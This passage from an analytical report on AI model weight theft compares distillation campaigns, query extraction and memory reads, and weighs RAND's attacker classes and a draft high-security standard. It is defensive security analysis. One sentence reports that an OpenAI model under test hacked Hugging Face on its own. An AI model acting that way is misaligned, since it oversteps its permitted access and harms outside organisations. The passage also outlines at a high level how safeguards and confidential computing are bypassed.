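Distillation gives up on the weights and aims for equal skill. The attacker sends the original many prompts $x$, keeps its answers $y$, and trains another model, usually called the student, to find those answers likely. In symbols, the attacker looks for student weights $\varphi$ that minimise

$$L(\varphi) = -\sum_{(x,\,y)} \sum_{t} \log q_\varphi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

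where $q_\varphi$ is the probability the student gives to the next token of the answer. This is how developers train language models anyway, with the original's answers in place of text written by people. The original's weights appear nowhere in the formula, so the student can have a different architecture or be much smaller. It also means that even a perfect score on these prompts would not bring the student's weights any closer to the original's. (The DeepSteal attack described earlier mixes the two routes, inferring some of the bits on the machine and filling in the rest by training.)

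Developers routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions. Most forbid customers from using their models' answers to train competing ones, and in 2026 several American companies and agencies accused Chinese laboratories of doing this on a huge scale.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In a letter to US senators, reported in June, Anthropic accused Alibaba's Qwen laboratory of generating nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June through 25,000 fake accounts (Constantin, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, 2026).

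By September the figures were much larger. The table gives those in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Accounts mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | Over 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Not given |
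| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Over 1,500 |

The totals cover periods of different lengths, so they are a poor way to rank the companies. DeepSeek's total was less than a twelfth of Alibaba's, but its daily rate was about half of Alibaba's. The June and September figures for Alibaba cover overlapping periods, so they cannot be added together.

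Also, not every exchange was a training example. Anthropic says that Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up answers it had already collected, and that Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training software. Still, the number of exchanges is large compared with what training needs. The experiment described earlier, which turned a raw model into a competent assistant, used about 930,000 examples, and Alibaba's reported total is 160 times that.

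The laboratories mainly wanted Claude's reasoning, the steps it writes out before answering, because a student model learns more from the steps than from the result. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and kept the answers for training. Anthropic names two more companies without giving totals. It says that SenseTime bought recorded conversations from resellers and that MiniMax set up a shell company to resell access to American models.

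In the same month, a joint advisory from three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), supported the main accusation. It says that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of how these companies develop models.

Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It says DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later in 2025. R1 was already public by then, though later versions of V3 could have used them. This is a reason not to rely on the advisory's details, but it doesn't undermine the general charge, which several companies have made separately.

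The accused companies have said little. AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) reported the June letter internationally, and Alibaba had not responded when the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times asked for comment. The newspaper's article, Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026), instead quotes Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, who says that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic wants to "kick away the ladder" behind it. That is a fair point about the technique, but it does not address the fake accounts. Lichtenberg (2026), writing in Fortune, describes a long-running global debate about when standard practice becomes fraud.

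### What a distilled copy inherits

A student model gets better at the kinds of task the attacker asked about, and apparently at some others. Anthropic says that in its own research, distilling a leading model's reasoning also helped the student with dangerous biological and hacking tasks, even when the exchanges contained little about those subjects. Anthropic has an interest in saying this and gives no figures, but the claim is plausible because reasoning is useful for almost everything.

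Anthropic also says that Claude's safeguards do not transfer. This must be true of filters that run separately from the model, because they are not part of its answers. It is less obvious for refusals. A student model trained on many refusals would learn to refuse, but a laboratory collecting useful answers has little reason to include refusals. The safety of the finished model then depends on what its new developer adds.

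A distilled copy doesn't behave exactly like the original. It still provides the first three of the five gains listed in the previous section, as any model of the attacker's own would: the attacker can run it privately, train it further and remove its safeguards. It is less useful for the other two. Attacks computed on the copy may fail against the original, particularly if the two models come from different families. Of the original's training data, the copy was exposed only to what appeared in the answers, so the attacker can't use it to check what else the original memorised.

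Distillation also requires a good model to start from and the computing power and staff to train it, none of which a stolen copy needs. But the distiller can choose a student small enough to run cheaply, while the thief has to run the original at full size or compress it.

### The routes side by side

| | Memory read | Solving for weights by queries | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Control of the host's software, a share of the GPU, or the hardware | An account, preferably one that returns scores | Accounts that return answers |
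| Result | The weights, if the thief gets all the parts and can sort them | Small networks almost whole, or one layer of a language model | A different model with similar skills |
| Fidelity | Exact, apart from errors in the capture | Nearly exact for whatever it recovers | Partial, and best on the tasks the attacker asked about |
| Cost | About $10 for a small device; no known price for a leading model | From under $0.10 for a logistic regression to an estimated $8,000 for one layer | Perhaps millions of dollars, plus training |
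| Time | Minutes to copy 140 GB once inside; minutes to months to get it out | Seconds to hours | Weeks to months |
| Traces | None in the query log; perhaps a crash, a restart or a large upload | Many strange queries in the provider's log | Millions of exchanges in the provider's log |
| Legal position | Usually a crime, though less clear on a device the attacker owns | Usually a breach of the terms of use | A breach of the terms, and fraud if the accounts are false; otherwise disputed |
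| Defence | Confidential computing, control of staff access, limits on outgoing data | Hiding or coarsening scores | Detecting linked accounts, checking identities, hiding the full reasoning |

Distillation would have cost Alibaba roughly $3 million if each of its 151 million exchanges had produced 1,000 tokens, at the price of $20 per million tokens used earlier. Long programming tasks would produce far more tokens and raise the cost. Shared subscriptions, which the agencies say the laboratories bought in bulk, would lower it, and if the laboratories used stolen payment cards, someone else would bear it.

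### Is a memory read always worse for the owner?

A thief who could get either the weights or answers to queries would gain more from the weights. With them, the thief can generate any number of answers, with the full reasoning and every token's probability, and distil those into a smaller model without using fake accounts. For one large model and one thief, it is therefore almost self-evident that a memory read is worse than query extraction.

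But an owner's losses also depend on how many people take the model and how often. Anthropic reports distillation by seven laboratories since February 2026. There seems to be no public record of anyone stealing a commercial language model by reading its memory. Suppose that a stolen copy would cost the owner an amount $L$, that each distilled copy costs a share $s$ of that, and that there are $n$ distillers. If $P$ is the chance of a theft from memory over the same period, distillation is the greater expected loss when

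$$n s > P$$

Distillation can do far less damage per copy than memory reads and still do more damage overall. With seven distillers and a share of only 5%, $P$ would have to exceed 35% for the owner to lose more from memory reads. The 5% is invented, and the losses would not simply add up if the seven laboratories were competing for the same customers.

A company that distills a model can also use the result more openly than one that steals the weights. Anyone who compared the weights could prove that a company was selling a stolen model, but a distilled model has its own weights, so its developer can sell it under its own name or even give it away. The agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, an open-weight model. If so, some of what Anthropic spent on Fable 5 went into a product that its customers can now download for free. It is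 unclear how much, because nobody outside these laboratories knows how good their models would have been without distillation.

The same applies to the danger to everyone else. Anthropic says that Zhipu ran a distillation campaign aimed at the hacking skills of leading American models before it released GLM 5.3, the free model that produced the Firefox attacks described earlier. A thief who had copied one of those American models by reading memory would have had a stronger model, but would probably have kept it private.

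A distiller can also keep up with the owner's improvements by querying each new version, whereas a thief would have to get back into the machine.

Distillation is harder to deny than it sounds, though. Anthropic traced the traffic well enough to name companies and the models they were training. While the campaigns were under way, it also banned accounts, began showing summaries in place of Claude's full reasoning, and started asking suspicious customers to prove their identity. Zhipu first tried to distil Fable's hacking skills, but gave up when the model's safeguards spoiled the results. The agencies go further and recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, though honest customers suspected by mistake would get altered answers too.

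These defences reduce the damage more than they prevent it. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to another. Zhipu turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, where it judged the safeguards to be weaker. But an owner who notices a distillation campaign after a month can still cut off the rest of it, which isn't possible after a memory read because the attacker already has the model.

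The claim fails in a different way for very simple models. If a bank's credit model is a logistic regression, anyone who can send it a few dozen queries and see the probabilities can recover every weight. Reading the machine's memory would give the attacker the same weights but take far more effort.

A laboratory that wanted a copy of a model that outsiders cannot query would have to get into the machines that run it or the storage that holds its weights, or find someone who already had access. Anthropic, for example, has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5, which it does not offer to the general public.

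## Which attackers are realistic

Researchers often choose attacks to test because they are new, whereas a thief wants the least troublesome way to get a model. An attacker is a realistic threat to a model's memory only if they pass four tests:

1. They can reach the position the attack needs, such as root control of the host, a share of the same GPU, or some undisturbed time with the hardware.
2. They have the skill and the money.
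3. Reading memory gets them more than an easier route would, such as copying a file, bribing an employee or paying for the service.
4. Nobody stops them before they have a complete copy.

Which attackers are realistic depends on whether the model runs on a phone, on a rented workstation GPU, in a customer's own server room, or in the datacentre that hosts a leading developer's best model.

### Five classes of attacker

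*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) is the usual starting point for the second test. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies for the report, which lists 38 attack vectors, or ways to get closer to the weights. It also sorts attackers into five classes by their resources and defines a security level for each. A system at level 3, for example, can probably stop attackers in the third class.

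| Class | Attacker | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | 1 | Days | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | 1 | Weeks | $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicate or insider | 10 | Months | $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operation by a leading state agency | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operation by a leading state | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

An insider has far less money than a crime syndicate but much better access. RAND puts them in the same class because robust protection against either takes about the same investment.

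Several of the 38 vectors would be steps towards reading memory, though none is simply that. The table gives RAND's estimates of the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Amateurs have the same chances as professionals, except at expanding their access and finding flaws in machine-learning software, where their chances are one band lower.

| Attack vector | Professional | Syndicate or insider | Standard state operation | Top-priority state operation |
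|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expanding illegitimate access, for example to root control | 40–60% | Over 80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Finding flaws in machine-learning software | 20–40% | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Direct physical access to sensitive systems | Up to 20% | 40–60% | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Physical access to devices elsewhere | Up to 20% | 40–60% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Planting portable devices | 20–40% | 60–80% | 60–80% | 60–80% |
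| Getting past physical access controls | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |
| Eavesdropping and wiretaps | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Side channels | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 40–60% |
| Penetrating physical hardware security | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 40–60% |

RAND also rates an armed break-in, at 60–80% for a top-priority state operation, and a military takeover, at 20–40%.

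These figures are expert judgement, not measurements. RAND describes each score as a rough "center of mass" of opinion, and most of the experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. They disagreed widely about physical access and especially about side channels, the subjects that matter most here.

The figures also assume an average technology company with basic security, unless the vector involves defeating a particular defence. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if they still need other attacks to obtain them. Multiplying the chance of getting into the building by the chance of beating the hardware would count some obstacles twice, because each score already allows for whatever the attacker has to do beforehand.

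A patient attacker can also try more than once. With a 20% chance each time, five independent attempts would succeed at least once in 67% of cases:

$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 0.67$$

In practice the attempts would often fail for the same reason, so the real gain from repetition is smaller.

Some of RAND's scores are out of date. RAND gave crime syndicates a 20–40% chance of stealing a model by distillation and even top-priority state operations only 40–60%. These estimates seem low given the campaigns that American companies reported in 2026. RAND warned that the distillation score could change quickly, but it gave no such warning about physical hardware security, where it rated insiders at 20% or less. That rating now looks too low for an insider who has root control and can open the case, since TEE.fail needed only cheap equipment.

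The scores are most useful for comparing routes of attack. A crime syndicate has a 60–80% chance of bribing someone for help and at most a 20% chance of penetrating the hardware. A standard state operation has a more than 80% chance of finding a less secure copy of the data. The third test is therefore likely to be the hardest for most attackers.

### A model on a phone

RAND's report covers only frontier models, so it has no estimates for phones. On a phone, the attacker is the owner, and an amateur could afford the simple tools that Sun and colleagues used. The developer can't see the theft happening, and a later update doesn't remove the stolen copy.

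Many apps leave their models unencrypted, so reading memory is worth the effort only when a model is encrypted and better than the free alternatives. Both conditions are most likely to hold for a specialised model that its maker licenses to many apps. A competitor could use a stolen copy without paying for a licence, or sell it.

Phone owners are realistic attackers against any valuable model that their phone decrypts in ordinary memory. If the model stays inside TrustZone, the phone's protected mode, the owner also needs a flaw in TrustZone, which puts the attack beyond most amateurs.

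### A model on a rented workstation GPU

Another customer on the same card needs only a rental account and no contact with the victim. *GPUBreach* and *GPUThor* showed that such a customer can take over the card's memory. Renting time is cheap, so the main obstacle is skill. University laboratories developed these attacks, and an ordinary criminal would probably have to wait until somebody turned them into a tool.

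It is harder to reach one particular model, because the provider decides which customers share a card. Suppose the model runs on one of 1,000 shared cards and each new rental puts the thief on one of them at random. The chance of landing on the right card at least once in 1,000 rentals is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

The thief would have to find usable bit flips on every new card before seeing what the neighbour was running. Finding them can now take about a minute with ECC off, but a provider might well notice a customer who starts and abandons a thousand rentals. The attack is much easier for a thief who would be happy with anybody's model.

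Most criminals want a model they can use, whichever company made it, and they can get one without copying anything. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an AI agent that takes over models exposed on the internet and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. The victim also pays for the computing, an advantage that a stolen copy would not offer.

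That leaves thieves who want the model itself, such as a competitor of a company that has fine-tuned a model on private records. If the card is shared and ECC is off, such a thief could pass all four tests, because the copying takes minutes and the data leave through the thief's own connection. With ECC on, the thief would need a lot of luck, and might crash the card and alert the provider. If the company rents the whole card, other customers have no access to it.

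The provider's staff are better placed than any customer to steal the model. If the victim rents a container on the provider's operating system, an administrator can usually copy the weight file, so they have no reason to read memory.

### A model in a customer's own server room

Some developers let a bank, hospital or government department run a model on its own machines. RAND calls this on-premises deployment and lists it as one of its five environments. The potential thief is then the customer or one of its employees. They already have root control, can open the case and can schedule downtime, while other attackers have to work for these advantages.

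An attacker who runs the model in their own server room can also afford the attack. The Hermes attack on PCIe traffic assumed this kind of attacker. A developer could respond by using confidential computing to release the decryption key only to a protected machine, but the attacker could forge the attestation that the machine is protected, as in TEE.fail. Accepting only approved processors helps much less here than in a datacentre, because the attacker has physical access to an approved processor.

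The customer can already run the model privately. A copy would also let it stop paying for the licence, use the model on more machines, or train it further against the developer's wishes. For an established bank, the saving is small compared with the risk of a lawsuit and the loss of a supplier. An employee who plans to sell or publish the model has more to gain and less to lose than the bank does.

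Outsiders can also break into the customer's network, which may be less secure than the developer's. Anthropic requires partners that host its models to match its own controls, including limits on access and protection against insiders. Those measures would help against an intruder or a single employee, but much less if the customer organisation itself decided to take the model.

Memory reading is probably most realistic for a large model in this setting, because the attacker passes the first two tests automatically and the developer can do little to stop them. The developer's surest protection is not to deploy its best models in other people's server rooms.

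### A frontier model in a datacentre

Other customers are mostly ruled out because leading models rarely share GPUs with them. Amateurs and lone professionals fail the second test. The remaining candidates are the best criminal groups, states, and insiders at the developer or the cloud provider, acting alone or for a state. An AI model could also be the intruder. According to CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026), an OpenAI model under test hacked the AI company Hugging Face on its own.

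What would it take to stop the strongest of them? The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues, named after RAND's fifth level, assumes an opponent with 1,000 people and a billion dollars. Its main example is a developer close to automating AI research, whose model would be worth more for its own work than for what customers pay. Earlier, this draft came up for its limits on outgoing data, but it also makes demands on the accelerators (the GPUs or similar chips) that bear directly on memory reads:

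- The accelerator itself, not the host's software, decides who can read its memory, so root control of the host is not enough.
- Accelerators encrypt what they send each other, so tapping the links yields nothing readable.
- Tamper protection covers the processor and its memory, where the weights have to be unencrypted.

Commercial hardware does not yet meet these demands. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs rely on the CPU's protected environment to isolate their memory and verify code, and that physical attacks remain out of scope. An attacker might also combine several approved operations to get data out, which current hardware cannot prevent. One answer is to run only combinations that have been checked in advance, but this makes the software more complicated. Chip designers need years to add new security features, which is partly why the group is aiming for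 2028 or 2029.

To guard against insiders, the draft allows only tested and signed code near the weights and bans interactive programming there, so an administrator could not simply log in and install a memory dumper. It also forbids anyone to be alone in the secure area. The draft leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

Security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, but this does not commit their companies to it. Developers currently promise less. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some commit to protecting their weights from crime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment.

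Anthropic has published unusually detailed information about which attackers its security is and isn't meant to stop. Its ASL-3 security standard, activated in May 2025, is meant to stop criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, most employees, and states that use untargeted methods. It does not cover states that specifically target the company, or about ten other groups with state-level resources. Anthropic said the models concerned would not meaningfully increase those groups' ability to do harm. That may be true, but this reason concerns only public safety, and a state might still want the model for other purposes.

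The exclusion of "sophisticated" insiders matters even more for memory reads. Anthropic defines them as people who have continuous access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. A developer's administrator with root control of a serving machine fits that definition. Anthropic (2026) records in its policy history that the exclusion covered only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" until the company broadened it in May 2025. These insiders still face controls, such as needing a colleague's approval for access to the weights and having that access expire automatically, but the company does not claim that the controls would stop them.

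A year later, the position had apparently changed little. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's full report, says that sophisticated insiders and states with new, unknown exploits remain out of scope, and that Anthropic believes no leading developer can yet stop them. In February, Anthropic (2026) had quoted RAND's judgement that level 5 is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic deserves credit for saying this openly, but the claim that nobody else does better is also convenient for the company, and outsiders have little information to check it against.

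So a determined state probably passes the first two tests, especially if it can recruit an insider. It passes the third more easily than a criminal would, because it has more use for a short lead. According to the blog post, Anthropic believes that stealing weights becomes more attractive as developers make distillation and other routes harder. The fourth test is the least certain, because limits on outgoing data work only against theft over the network.

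Even with an insider's help, a state might not read memory. An insider at the developer who can approve or change software would do better to copy the model file or obtain its decryption key. Reading memory makes more sense for an insider at the cloud provider, who can reach the machines but not the developer's storage. If the GPUs are in confidential mode, that insider must also forge an attestation or find another flaw.

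### Known thefts and leaks

The public record contains few cases of anyone taking weights, and none of the known ones involved a memory read. RAND counted one known leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time, and arguably a second:

- In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers. Within about a week, somebody had posted a download link on a public forum.
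- In January 2024, a model from the French company Mistral appeared online. Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it.

Both leaks started with a legitimate copy of the weight file. The Mistral case is also the closest real example of the disloyal employee in a customer's server room, and that employee evidently did not need a bus analyser to obtain the weights.

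The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, and there appears to have been none in 2026. In October 2022 NovelAI, which sells story-writing and image generation, announced that an intruder had broken into its code repositories, and its image model then circulated online. That arguably counts as theft of weights, but the model was small and specialised, and the intruder got stored files rather than reading a machine's memory.

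Two incidents in 2026 came close to model theft in other ways. In April, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's service, which for about two weeks gave access to Mythos Preview, a model not on general sale. TNW's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that nobody took any weights. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip and closed it within 90 minutes. Obtaining the key was a much easier way to use a restricted model than stealing its weights.

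*Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November an intruder got into systems that serve models to customers and replaced the model behind a service of Prime Intellect, a company that hosts open models. The substitute answered requests that the original would have refused, but scored the same on two tests of ability. The original was an open-weight model, so there was nothing secret to steal. But an intruder who can change which weights a server loads may well be able to copy them, and this one kept control for more than two days.

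### What the lack of known cases can show

All three leaked models became known because somebody put them online. The public would not have found a model that a thief kept private, so the known cases mainly involve thieves who wanted attention or wanted to share.

The importance of this depends on how likely a theft is to become public. If each of $k$ thefts becomes known with probability $d$, independently of the others, the chance that none of them does is

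$$(1-d)^k$$

The lack of publicly known thefts is fairly good evidence that criminals rarely succeed, because those who steal a model to sell it or blackmail its owner have to tell somebody. It is poor evidence about states. RAND reports that most long-running intrusions by capable attackers last for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the public never hears about the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they know of. Invented numbers can illustrate the difference. Suppose there had been ten thefts. If half of all thefts became public, a rate that fits criminals, the chance of hearing about none would be about 0.1%. If only one in twenty did, which fits states, the chance would be about 60%.

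The distillation campaigns are a more useful clue, because the accused companies would have had little reason to query Claude through fake accounts if they already had its weights. This suggests that none of them had a recent copy, though an intelligence service could have had one and kept it from them.

Memory reads are particularly hard to trace because the reading itself may leave no record. A device on the bus copies the traffic without changing it, and a GPU does not normally log which program read which address. If a stolen model did surface, its weights would be the same whether the thief had copied them from a file or from memory. The format might help investigators a little, since a dump from a serving machine would contain the rounded weights that the operator runs, but a thief could have found those in a file too.

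The steps around the memory read are easier to notice than the read itself. An attacker may have to replace a driver, restart a server, open its case or crash a GPU with a memory error. Operators see such events all the time for innocent reasons. An operator that investigated every unexplained one would have much better grounds for saying nobody had read its models from memory than one that had never heard of a theft.
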